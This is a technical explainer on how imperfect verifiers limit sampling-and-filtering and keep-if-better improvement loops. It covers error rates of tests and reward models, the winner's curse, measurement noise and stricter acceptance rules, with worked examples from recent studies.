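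Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For many of these models, even the passing programs were correct less often than a first attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so unlimited resampling could not match GPT-4o's accuracy. This limit depends on the test suite as much as on the generator, however. Stroebl and colleagues trace most of the effect to a subset of tasks with poor tests, and better tests would raise the limit without any change to the models.

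They also asked what happens if returning a wrong program does harm, as a hidden bug might. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a set number of points, and returning nothing scored zero. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though no points were deducted for making more attempts.

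The odds formula explains why stopping early can help. Returning an accepted answer is worthwhile only if its odds of being correct exceed the penalty for an error, here 4. With *t*/*f* = 90, that requires a hit rate of at least 4.3%. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so a long run of rejections is evidence that the hit rate is below that threshold. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and slowly for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

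### What a stricter threshold can achieve

A test suite has one fixed pair of error rates, but a verifier that gives scores has a threshold that its user can adjust. Raising it lowers both the true positive rate *t* and the false positive rate *f*. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots *t* against *f* for every threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given problem, the accuracy of sampling and filtering depends only on the hit rate and this curve.

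As the threshold rises, both rates approach zero, and the accuracy depends on their ratio near that point. Suppose that the curve starts as a straight line with a slope of 90. Halving the false positive rate then also halves the true positive rate, so the loop needs twice as many samples and becomes no more accurate. The ceiling is

odds of a hit × slope of the curve at zero false positives.

If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy has no ceiling below 100%, and a strict enough threshold reaches 100% with a finite average number of samples. Drawing a fixed number of samples and returning the highest-scoring one leads to the same ceiling. If the curve is concave, this method is never more accurate than sampling until acceptance with the same average number of samples.

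Accuracy with few samples does not predict the maximum accuracy that more samples can achieve. With few samples, accuracy depends on the lenient end of the curve, which shows how well the verifier rejects obviously bad answers. With many, it depends on how well the verifier ranks the few answers it scores highest. Dorner and colleagues observed this on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few samples, but their results diverged as the number of samples grew.

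For individual questions, they drew 1,000 answers, had other models score them, and predicted the accuracy of both methods from the ROC curve. On one question they discuss in detail, the predictions were off by less than one percentage point. The same 1,000 answers supplied both the curve and the simulated results, so this confirms the algebra more than it tests prediction on new data. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the analysis. It combines the ROC curve with the generator's coverage to calculate how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible policy.

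The ceiling may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues prove that a model that ideally maximizes an accept-or-reject reward, while otherwise staying as close as possible to its original behaviour, has the same distribution of answers as the accepted samples. Such a model would answer correctly on the first try about as often as the filtering loop does, without resampling.

### Checking every step

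A generator can fail almost every time on a problem with many steps, even if each step is only moderately hard. If it gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.1, it produces a fully correct solution about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the generator retries that step until it passes, the whole solution takes about 200 single-step attempts on average.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, prove a theorem based on this idea. They assume that on a share γ of problems, the generator finds a correct next step with probability at least α, provided that all earlier steps are correct. A correct step must also make progress, since a valid but pointless step could lead to a dead end. The loop keeps the first step that the verifier accepts, moves on to the next, and outputs "I don't know" if it runs out of tries on any step. The number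 of tries needed per step grows as 1/α but only logarithmically with the number of steps. In the example above, 76 tries per step keep the chance of running out below 1%.

The verifier's two kinds of error affect the guarantee differently. The probability of a wrong solution is at most ε_s, which depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong steps. The probability of "I don't know" is at most (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ, where ε_c depends on how often the verifier rejects correct steps and δ is a small allowance for bad luck. A group of generators can also satisfy the assumption together, as long as at least one of them has a fair chance at each step. For example, one may be good at calculus and another at geometry.

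False positives matter more when checking steps because they accumulate. With *t* = 0.9, *f* = 1% and a 10% chance of a correct step, each accepted step is correct 91% of the time, but all 20 are correct only 15% of the time. For 91% of complete solutions to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.05% per step. Checking steps therefore solves the problem of the tiny hit rate but requires a verifier with far fewer false positives. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* likewise warns that seemingly harmless errors in a learned verifier can grow into catastrophic failures during step-by-step generation.

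Such a verifier may be hard to learn. Balcan and colleagues consider a learner that searches for the right verifier among a finite set of candidates and is told after each verdict whether it was correct. With 1,000 candidates, a learner that is allowed both to accept wrong steps and to reject correct ones needs to make at most about ten mistakes. If it must never accept a wrong step, it may have to make 999. For some sets of candidates, allowing one false acceptance reduces those 999 mistakes to one.

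The examples the verifier learns from also matter. If it trains only on records of a perfect verifier working with the generator, it never sees what the generator does after a correct step is rejected, which may be to propose an unfamiliar wrong one. Balcan and colleagues construct cases in which a verifier trained this way must either reject many correct steps or accept wrong ones far more often than if it had trained on its own interactions with the generator. The theorem also assumes that one of the candidates is perfect, and that an expert or a set of reference solutions can be consulted during training. It shows what is possible in principle, without experiments on language models.

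### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

The calculations so far hold the verifier's error rates fixed while the generator changes. In practice, those rates change with the generator. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a verifier whose true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger. The figures come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 language models as both generators and verifiers on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems in logical and scientific reasoning. The verifiers had no answer key. To compare error detection on the same problems for every generator, Zhou and colleagues used only those on which every generator had made at least one mistake.

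The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%. If its true positive rate stayed the same, the stronger generator's odds of writing a correct solution would have to be 2.6 times as high for its accepted answers to be equally reliable. For example, if 40% of the weaker generator's solutions were correct, about 63% of the stronger one's would have to be.

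Zhou and colleagues explain this by the kinds of mistakes generators make. Weak generators contradict themselves or make other visible errors. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looks sound. A separate language model that searched the solutions for surface errors found fewer in those from stronger generators.

Problem difficulty mainly affects the true positive rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study's verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. The verifiers often worked out their own solution for comparison, and on hard problems that solution was frequently wrong. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. A low hit rate on a hard problem therefore tends to come with a lower *t*.

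How often unit tests accept wrong programs also depends on the generator. Using the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, Iyengar found that the share of wrong HumanEval programs passing the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues report a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. The odds formula shows how both trends can hold. Suppose the weak model has a hit rate of 10%, the strong one has a hit rate of 87%, and the tests accept every correct program. Then 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 96% of the strong model's, because the strong model's higher hit rate more than offsets the larger share of its wrong programs that pass.

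Part of the problem may be a badly set threshold, at least for verifiers that give scores; a fixed test suite has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar examined 19 reward models on answers from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 still did so, which is about what chance would produce. This result covers only one pair of generators, but it suggests remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes.

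### When the weaker model is good enough

Filtering helps weak generators more because they make more obvious mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter 64 solutions per problem from each generator and measured the share of accepted solutions that were correct. Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after.

This result comes from 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, which the tested models solved 70 to 80% of the time on average. On the full sets of problems, filtering mostly closed 30 to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator. Some of this narrowing would occur even if both models' errors were equally easy to detect, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. With *t*/*f* = 5, for example, hit rates of 60% and 70% become accuracies of 88% and 92%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 4. The strong generator's remaining advantage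 may still matter, but a weaker generator with a strong verifier can be better value if sampling from it costs much less than using a larger model.

A weak verifier can also match a strong one. GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on the output of strong generators. Both verifiers recognized correct answers to the easy problems, but neither was reliable on the hard ones, and both missed many of the strong generators' mistakes. In these cases, filtering with either verifier added about 10 points or less. A better verifier helped on problems of medium difficulty, where verification accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve the problems.

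If no good verifier is available, one can improve the generator instead. In the odds formula, a verifier that accepts every correct answer and rejects 75% of wrong ones multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4, and so does raising the hit rate from 20% to 50%. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, raise the hit rate on a single hard problem without checking any answers to it. One copy of Qwen3-8B writes related practice problems with their own tests, and another copy trains on them before attempting the original problem.

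They tested the method on competitive programming problems that the untrained model solved at least once but in fewer than 70% of 512 attempts. The verifiers ranged from rejecting no wrong programs to rejecting all of them. The method did best at every verifier strength, and its lead over the best alternative grew as the verifier got weaker. With no verifier, it raised the average share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. The lead grew partly because the measure counts only accepted programs, and a perfect verifier accepts only correct ones, whichever method produced them. The method did not help on problems where the untrained model's success rate was close to zero.

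### Combining weak verifiers

Several mediocre verifiers can together act as a good one. Suppose each verifier accepts a fraction *t* of correct answers and *f* of wrong ones. If their errors are independent given whether the answer is correct, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by that verifier's *t*/*f*, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones has a *t*/*f* of 5, so when two such independent verifiers both accept an answer, its odds of being correct rise 25-fold.

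This rule requires knowing each verifier's error rates, which normally takes many labelled answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) presents Weaver, a system that estimates these rates almost without labels. Weaver converts all scores to accept-or-reject votes and drops the verifiers that seem uninformative. If errors are independent, how often any two verifiers agree depends only on their error rates and the overall share of correct answers. Weaver estimates that share from labels for 1% of the data, then fits the error rates to all the observed agreements.

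With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and a pool of reward models and judges of similar size or smaller, Weaver selected a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average. That was 14.5 points better than taking the first answer and about level with o3-mini, a model OpenAI trained specifically to reason. Weighting the verifiers matters because their quality varies widely. In a comparison with 33 verifiers, the best weights learned from full labels beat a simple average by up to 11.2 points. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score, which kept 98.7% of the accuracy while cutting the computation needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

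Real verifiers often share mistakes, which makes the product of their ratios too optimistic. In Iyengar's analysis of Weaver's published scores, choosing the answer with the highest combined score was right 86 to 93% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, while a single call to one randomly chosen judge was right 46 to 49% of the time. A combined verifier therefore needs testing on a labelled sample from each new domain.

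### A low hit rate with strong checking

In research mathematics, a generator that usually fails can still be very productive. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch reported that month that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 of these problems, or about 9%.

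At that success rate, most unfiltered output would be wrong. With a verifier at *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 1%, 90% of the accepted results would be correct. A proof checker does better. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. For those results, the generator's low success rate is no longer a reason to doubt the proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, a kind of mistake that such a check is designed to catch. The three may still have included proof code, because checking a proof does not check the text around it.

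A checked proof also doesn't guarantee that the code states the right problem. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof checker Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original question into that statement. When one system translated questions automatically and then proved the resulting statements, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. If a faulty translation makes a statement trivially true, more sampling only finds a trivial proof sooner. For problems with very low hit rates, the remaining false positives therefore come mostly from the translation, and a careful human check of each statement takes the same effort however many proofs the generator attempts.

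## Keeping a change if it scores better: proposal spread against measurement error

In a keep-if-better loop, an edit usually raises or lowers true quality by some number of points, and the verifier measures that change with some error. Hu and Tang assume that the true effects are normally distributed with mean μ (the proposal bias) and standard deviation *s* (the proposal spread), and that the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *e*.

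On a test set of *n* pass-or-fail items, the measurement error *e* is √(*v*/*n*). The per-item variance *v* is close to the share of items where the old and new versions get different results, because items that both versions pass or both versions fail do not affect the comparison. In Hu and Tang's runs, *v* ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2, so *e* was 4 to 11 points with 16 items and 1 to 3 points with 256.

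Some of this error arises even when the model hasn't changed. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored an untrained model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with sampling randomness switched off. On the second pass, 6 failures became successes and 9 successes became failures, mainly because servers process requests in batches, which can change a model's answer. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, 15 flips amount to a measurement error of about 1.9 points when comparing two identical models. When Xu and colleagues instead judged each problem by 128 sampled answers, only one problem appeared to change.

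### How much of a measured lead is real

Animal breeders face the same problem. A breeder who keeps the cows with the highest milk yields also picks some that merely had better feed that year, and their calves do not inherit that advantage. The breeder's equation is

*R* = *h*²*S*,

where *S* is the selected animals' lead over the herd average and *R* is the lead of their offspring. The heritability *h*² is the share of the variance in yield that comes from inherited differences. In an improvement loop, *S* is the measured lead of the chosen proposal over the average proposal in its round, *R* is its true lead, and

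*h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

If spread and measurement error are equal, half of a measured lead is real. In Johannsen's experiment with genetically identical beans, *h*² was zero.

The equation also gives the value of choosing the best of *K* proposals. If the errors are independent, measured effects have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²). The highest of *K* independent normal draws lies on average κ_*K* standard deviations above the mean, where κ_*K* is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The best-scoring proposal therefore has an average measured lead of κ_*K*√(*s*² + *e*²). Multiplying by *h*² gives its true lead:

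κ_*K* · *s*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

When *e* is much larger than *s*, the lead is about κ_*K* *s*²/*e*, so doubling the spread quadruples the lead, while halving the error only doubles it. When *s* is much larger than *e*, the lead is about κ_*K* *s*, and reducing the error barely increases it. When *s* = *e*, a perfect verifier would multiply the lead by 1.4, and doubling the spread would multiply it by 2.5.

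A given percentage improvement in spread therefore always helps more than the same percentage improvement in measurement, but it may be harder to get. Halving *e* takes four times as many test items, but this method is reliable. There is no comparable standard method for doubling *s*, and a generator that makes more drastic edits may also make worse ones on average.

The winner's measured lead exceeds its true lead by κ_*K* *e*²/√(*s*² + *e*²). This overstatement is called the winner's curse, and it occurs because the proposal that scores best usually has a favorable measurement error as well as high true quality. With four proposals and *s* = *e* = 2 points, the measured lead is 2.9 points but the true lead is only 1.5. Scoring more proposals increases the true lead and the overstatement in the same proportion.

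Hu and Tang tested this prediction on rewrites they had scored on 600 held-out questions. They repeatedly split the questions into a small selection set and a larger remainder, picked the best rewrite of each round on the selection set, and compared its lead on the two parts. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the predicted ratio of real to measured lead was off by 0.064 on average. Replacing the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects reduced the error to 0.034. The normal model overestimated the ratio where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad.

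With 16 questions, only 1 to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. Spread also varied widely. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote instructions for Banking77, where the task is to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, its rewrites had a spread of 0.6 points. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type of answer, the same model's rewrites had a spread of 7.1 points.

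Choosing among proposals is also easier than deciding whether the best one beats the current version. If the current version happens to score badly on the selection set, the loop overestimates every proposal's improvement over it. This shared error cancels when the loop ranks the proposals, but not when it compares them with the current version. Only the error specific to each proposal affects the ranking, and in Hu and Tang's runs it accounted for 44 to 60% of the total error variance.

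### Whether to accept a single change

Suppose that the generator proposes one edit and the loop accepts it if its measured effect is positive. With σ² = *s*² + *e*², the expected gain is

μΦ(μ/σ) + (*s*²/σ)φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a given point. The loop accepts a proportion Φ(μ/σ) of all edits, so the first term is what it would gain or lose by accepting that many at random. The second term is what it gains by selecting on the score.

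If edits lose 2 points on average, with a spread of 2, a loop with a perfect verifier accepts the 16% that help and gains an average of 0.17 points per proposal. With a measurement error of 2 points, the loop accepts 24% of edits and loses an average of 0.04 points per proposal. The loop breaks even at an error of about 1.75 points.

A stricter rule can prevent the loss without better measurement. Given a measured effect *m*, the best estimate of the true effect is μ + *h*²(*m* − μ), which is positive only if

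*m* > −μ*e*²/*s*².

In the example, this threshold is 2 points. The loop then accepts only 8% of edits and gains 0.05 points per proposal. The table compares this rule with keeping every edit that scores better, in several cases.

| Average effect (μ) | Spread (*s*) | Measurement error (*e*) | Gain, keep if better | Gain, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | −0.04 | +0.05 |
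| −1 | 2 | 2 | +0.17 | +0.20 |
| −2 | 4 | 2 | +0.64 | +0.64 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

Starting from the second row, raising the average edit's effect by one point helps as much as removing all measurement error, and doubling the spread helps far more. With a spread of 0.5 points, only about one edit in 30,000 is an improvement, so even a perfect verifier gains almost nothing. It can only stop the loop from losing 0.30 points per proposal, which refusing all edits would do without a verifier.

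The right threshold depends heavily on the spread. On TREC, the later rewrites by a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 13.5 points on average, with a spread of 7.1. If *v* is 0.1 and the loop tests on 16 items, the formula gives a threshold of about 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's later rewrites for Banking77 lost only 0.2 points on average, with a spread of 0.6. The same *v* and number of items give them a threshold of about 35 points, because when edits differ this little, even a large measured gain is nearly all luck. With 256 items, the two thresholds fall to about 1 and 2 points.

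### Many rough scores or a few careful ones

A loop with a fixed evaluation budget can score many proposals roughly or a few carefully. Suppose it can run 1,024 evaluations per round, with a proposal spread of 2 points, a per-item variance of 0.1 and independent errors. The table gives the winner's true lead over the average proposal for three ways of splitting the budget. The last two columns give the expected gain per round if the average proposal lowers the score by 2 points.

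| Proposals × items | Measurement error | True lead over average proposal | Gain at μ = −2, keep if better | Gain at μ = −2, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 256 | 2.0 points | 1.46 points | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| 16 × 64 | 4.0 points | 1.59 points | −0.40 | +0.06 |
| 64 × 16 | 7.9 points | 1.15 points | −0.85 | 0.00 |

Of the splits compared, the middle one gives the largest lead, 1.59 points, although eight proposals with 128 items each would give 1.66. If the average proposal neither helps nor hurts, the lead equals the gain, and the middle split is best. If the average proposal loses 2 points, a lead of 1.59 does not make up for the loss. With 16 roughly measured proposals, at least one nearly always scores above the current version, so the loop accepts a change almost every round and performance falls. In that case, it is better to measure four proposals carefully. The more harmful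 the average edit, the more of the budget should go to measuring each one.

Hu and Tang tried several splits of 256 evaluations per round, but results varied no more between splits than between repeated runs. Their experiments with two prompt optimizers are more informative. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions and then searches among them. With the proposals held nearly constant, enlarging the validation set from 16 to 256 questions raised the held-out gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points. GEPA keeps writing new programs until its budget runs out. After 2,250 evaluations, it had collected 91 programs with the small validation set and 9 with the large one, but its held-out gains on TREC were nearly the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points.

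In GEPA, more proposals made up for noisier scores. However, the runs with 16 validation questions called the model that writes new programs about 107 times, compared with 10 times or fewer in the runs with 256. If writing a proposal costs much more than scoring an answer, the larger validation set reaches the same result for less money.

### What loops report and what they gain

Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses for their main study before the runs began. A model rewrote its own instructions for 20 rounds, using the same selection set throughout. They ran each combination of task, model and set size eight times. The table gives average results for plain keep-if-better. The last two columns show how far the final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy.

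| Task and model size | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Score excess, 16 items | Score excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | +13.7 | +24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | +14.0 | +20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | +1.5 | +3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The larger set made the loop's own score much more accurate on every task, but it clearly raised the real gain only on TREC. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, so the true difference could be zero or a few points. In the Banking77 runs where Hu and Tang scored all of this model's later rewrites on held-out questions, only 4% of them helped, which left few good rewrites for a better verifier to find.

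A stronger generator had an effect of similar size on TREC. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the loop gained 26.1 points with a 16-item set, slightly more than the small model gained with its own rewrites and 256 items. On the other tasks, the same pairing with 16 items ended below its starting instruction, by 2.3 points on Banking77 and by 3.3 (standard error 3.5) on GSM8K. After the first round, only 9 to 20% of the larger model's rewrites improved on the current version.

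Much of the gain in these studies comes from replacing a one-sentence instruction. With the newer Qwen3.5-4B, the first round produced 90 to 112% of the final gain. Hu and Tang therefore restarted this model's loop from a competent instruction. On Banking77, 45% of rewrites still improved on it, but only 5% did so by more than 2 points. Over eight runs that used 16 items for selection, the selection score rose by 11.7 points while held-out accuracy rose by 0.2. On TREC, the selection score rose by 14.8 points and held-out accuracy fell by 1.5. With 256 items, held-out accuracy rose by 2.0 points on Banking77 and 4.6 on TREC. As a loop improves, the remaining gains shrink, so the same test set becomes less adequate for detecting them.

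Loops that edit programs have the same problem with small tests. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) used an evolutionary search to combine models of 1 to 3 billion parameters into pipelines that write code, run it and repair it. The search scored each pipeline on 25 problems, so one lucky answer moved a score by 4 percentage points. McAndrews then ran four configurations five times each on all 164 HumanEval problems. Their averages were 5 to 7% below their earlier single-run scores. For example, the best pipeline from the search had solved 106 problems in one run but averaged 98.2.

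Selection by the search cannot explain all of this drop, because one of the four configurations was a single model that the search had not chosen. A run picked without regard to its score is as likely to score too low as too high. All four scores fell, which suggests that good runs were also selected in some other way, or that the two rounds of testing differed.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the winner's curse for eleven open models whose prompts they had tuned on mathematics and law questions. On the items used to choose it, the best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, depending on the subject and tuning method. Part of this excess is the best prompt's real lead over the others, because the reference gives all shortlisted prompts nearly equal weight. They repeatedly chose a prompt on half of the items and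 scored it on the other half. Compared with these held-out scores, the winner's score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points too high. Even an error of this size matters when a tuned prompt and the default differ by a point or less.

A small set of held-out questions can correct the gain a loop reports. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late version on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. For loops with 16-item sets, this took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what the loop had used. Rescoring removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is still about as large as the average gain in those runs, so confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

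### Reusing the same items

The formulas assume that each decision uses fresh items. When a loop reuses one set of items, the current version's score keeps the upward error that helped it win. In the main study, with 16 items, this error averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. With 256 items, it rose from zero to 1.7 points.

Reusing test items makes the loop's score less accurate, but it can also make the loop less likely to accept changes. A new proposal has to beat the current version's inflated score, so it faces a hidden threshold unless it benefits from the same luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and found signs of it in the size of the winner's curse. For changes accepted in the first round, before any reuse, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 items, and the actual figure was 9.1. The match is this close partly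 because of averaging, as predictions for single settings were off by up to 6 points. For changes that replaced an already selected version, the model that assumes fresh items predicts 9.7 points, but the actual overstatement was only 5.2.

If a hidden threshold protects the loop from harmful edits, drawing fresh items every round could do harm. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, TREC with 64 items and three runs. With fresh items, the loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and their held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The comparison is weak because the fresh-item runs also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. But the result fits the model, in which fresh noise gives harmful proposals a new chance to pass every round.

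The hidden threshold may also block real improvements. In late rounds, 14% of rewrites had held-out gains between 0 and 1.8 points, and the loop accepted almost none of them. Gains that small are within the measurement error of a 600-question test, so these rewrites may not have been improvements.

### Stricter acceptance rules

Keep-if-better uses the wrong threshold whenever the average proposal is harmful, and a stricter rule does better for single decisions on fresh items. Hu and Tang estimated μ and *s* from pilot runs and accepted a change only if its estimated true effect was positive. With 16 items, this rule gained an average of 0.28 points per decision, whereas keep-if-better lost 0.47. Always picking the truly best option would have gained 1.40 points. With 128 items, the two rules were nearly equal, gaining 0.66 and 0.50 points respectively.

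In complete runs on reused items, the advantage disappeared. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better (standard error 1.1). A rule that chose a rewrite on half of the items and required it to also win on the other half ended 1.6 points below keep-if-better. A conventional significance test did far worse on TREC, where it lost 7.4 of the smaller model's 13.7 points and nearly all of the larger model's 14.0. Such a test sets its threshold from *e* alone, regardless of how good or varied the proposals are.

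One explanation is lock-in, since keep-if-better is already stricter than it looks when items are reused. Another is that pilot estimates can be wrong. The pilot-based rule did worst on GSM8K, where its values for μ and *s* came from a single run.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports much better results for a strict rule. PACE compares the old and new versions one question at a time, and whenever exactly one of them is right, it bets half of its imaginary money on the new version. It accepts the change once a stake of 1 has grown to 20. If the new version is no better, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. In ZayxShawn's tests, a separate language model proposed edits to the prompts of small models, and the loop reused 40 questions for selection. When no real improvement was available, keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run and the weakest model lost 4.9 points, while PACE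 accepted almost no changes.

ZayxShawn also planted one harmful instruction whose removal raised the score by more than 50 points. Both rules led to its removal, but 30 to 42% of the changes that keep-if-better accepted were useless or harmful. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 74 points on average with PACE and 54 with keep-if-better, a difference within the variation between runs.

The two studies differ mainly in the size of the available gains. PACE accepts an edit only if it has at least eight more wins than losses, which is easy for an edit worth 50 points and nearly impossible for one worth 5 points on a 16-item set. When ZayxShawn made the planted instruction milder, so that removing it gained about 18 points, keep-if-better captured the full gain and PACE captured 14 points. Hu and Tang's loops on TREC improved through several moderate steps, which a strict test tends to reject.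 Hu and Tang also saw a loss from keep-if-better in exploratory runs on Banking77, but not in the main study.

A strict rule for keeping changes rejects fewer real improvements when the tests are large enough. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits itself overnight, usually testing each version on at least 64 tasks. On one night, an edit seemed to raise the number of completed tasks, though never by more than two standard errors. Tests on reserved tasks did not confirm the rise, and the agent withdrew the edit. Most nights produced no lasting change, but the agent kept one edit that clearly passed its tests.

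Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, devised a rule, REUSE, that allows a loop to keep the same test set and still guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every accepted change is a real improvement. REUSE tells the generator only whether a change was accepted, never its score. The test set can then influence later proposals only through the sequence of decisions, and the number of possible sequences is finite. REUSE divides its allowed error among all of them, so the required evidence grows as the run goes on. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is

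√[2*d* ln(2/δ) / *n*],

where *d* is the share of items on which the two versions differ and δ is the error allowed for that comparison. With eight proposals per round, 2,000 items, *d* = 5% and a total error of 5%, this is 1.9 points in the first round. By round 100, after three accepted changes, it is 4.3 points.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a language model that proposed changes to a program for classifying forest types. Over 30 runs with 2,000 items, keep-if-better accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 were not improvements. REUSE accepted about a quarter as many, and all of them were improvements. Yet the final programs gained nearly the same amount over the start, 7.04 and 7.02 points. A simpler correction for repeated testing also avoided false acceptances but gained only 2.35 points. With 10,000 items, it gained 6.90 points, close to the 7.19 gained by each of the other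 two.

The 75 false acceptances did so little harm because the measurement was precise. With 2,000 items and a per-item variance of 0.1, *e* is 0.7 points, so a harmful change can usually pass only if the harm is small. With 16 items, *e* is about 8 points, and a change that lowers the true score by several points can pass easily.

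## Where repeated noisy steps come to rest

The proposal bias μ falls as a keep-if-better loop makes progress, until the harmful edits that pass the verifier by luck cancel out the helpful ones. In *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, Li calculates the level at which this happens for loops that rescore both versions at every comparison.

### The balance between drift and selection

If a loop accepted every edit, the quality of the versions it visited would vary around a long-run average μ₀ with a standard deviation σ₀. Both values depend only on the generator. When edits are small, σ₀ is much larger than the proposal spread *s*, which is the spread in the effects of single edits.

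Now suppose that the loop keeps an edit only if it scores higher, and that each score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If quality along the unselected walk is also normally distributed, the loop settles at an average quality of

μ₀ + βσ₀², where β = 2/(√π σ) ≈ 1.128/σ.

| Case | μ₀ | σ₀ | σ | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 3 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Half the verifier noise | 50 | 3 | 1.5 | 56.8 |
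| Twice the generator's spread | 50 | 6 | 3 | 63.5 |
| Better average under unselected editing | 55 | 3 | 3 | 58.4 |

Halving the verifier noise doubles the loop's lead over μ₀, while doubling the generator's spread quadruples it.

The gain formula for a single edit gives the quality at which the loop settles. In the starting case, suppose that each edit pulls quality 1% of the way back towards μ₀ and adds random variation with a standard deviation (*s*) of 0.42 points. The error on a measured change (*e*) is √2 × 3, or 4.2 points, which is so much larger than the effect of an edit that the loop accepts about half of all edits. At a quality of 53.4, the average edit loses 0.034 points, so accepting half of them at random would lower quality by 0.017 points per round. Selection raises quality by about *s*²/(*e*√(2π)) per round, which is also 0.017 points, so the two effects cancel. The downward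 pull grows with quality, so on average quality rises below 53.4 and falls above it. A loop that starts at 57 points therefore gets worse on average.

With a pull of 0.5% and a correspondingly smaller variation, the loss and the gain would both halve. The size of the edits therefore determines how fast the loop reaches its resting level, but not the level itself. In this example, the loop covers half the remaining distance in about 140 rounds.

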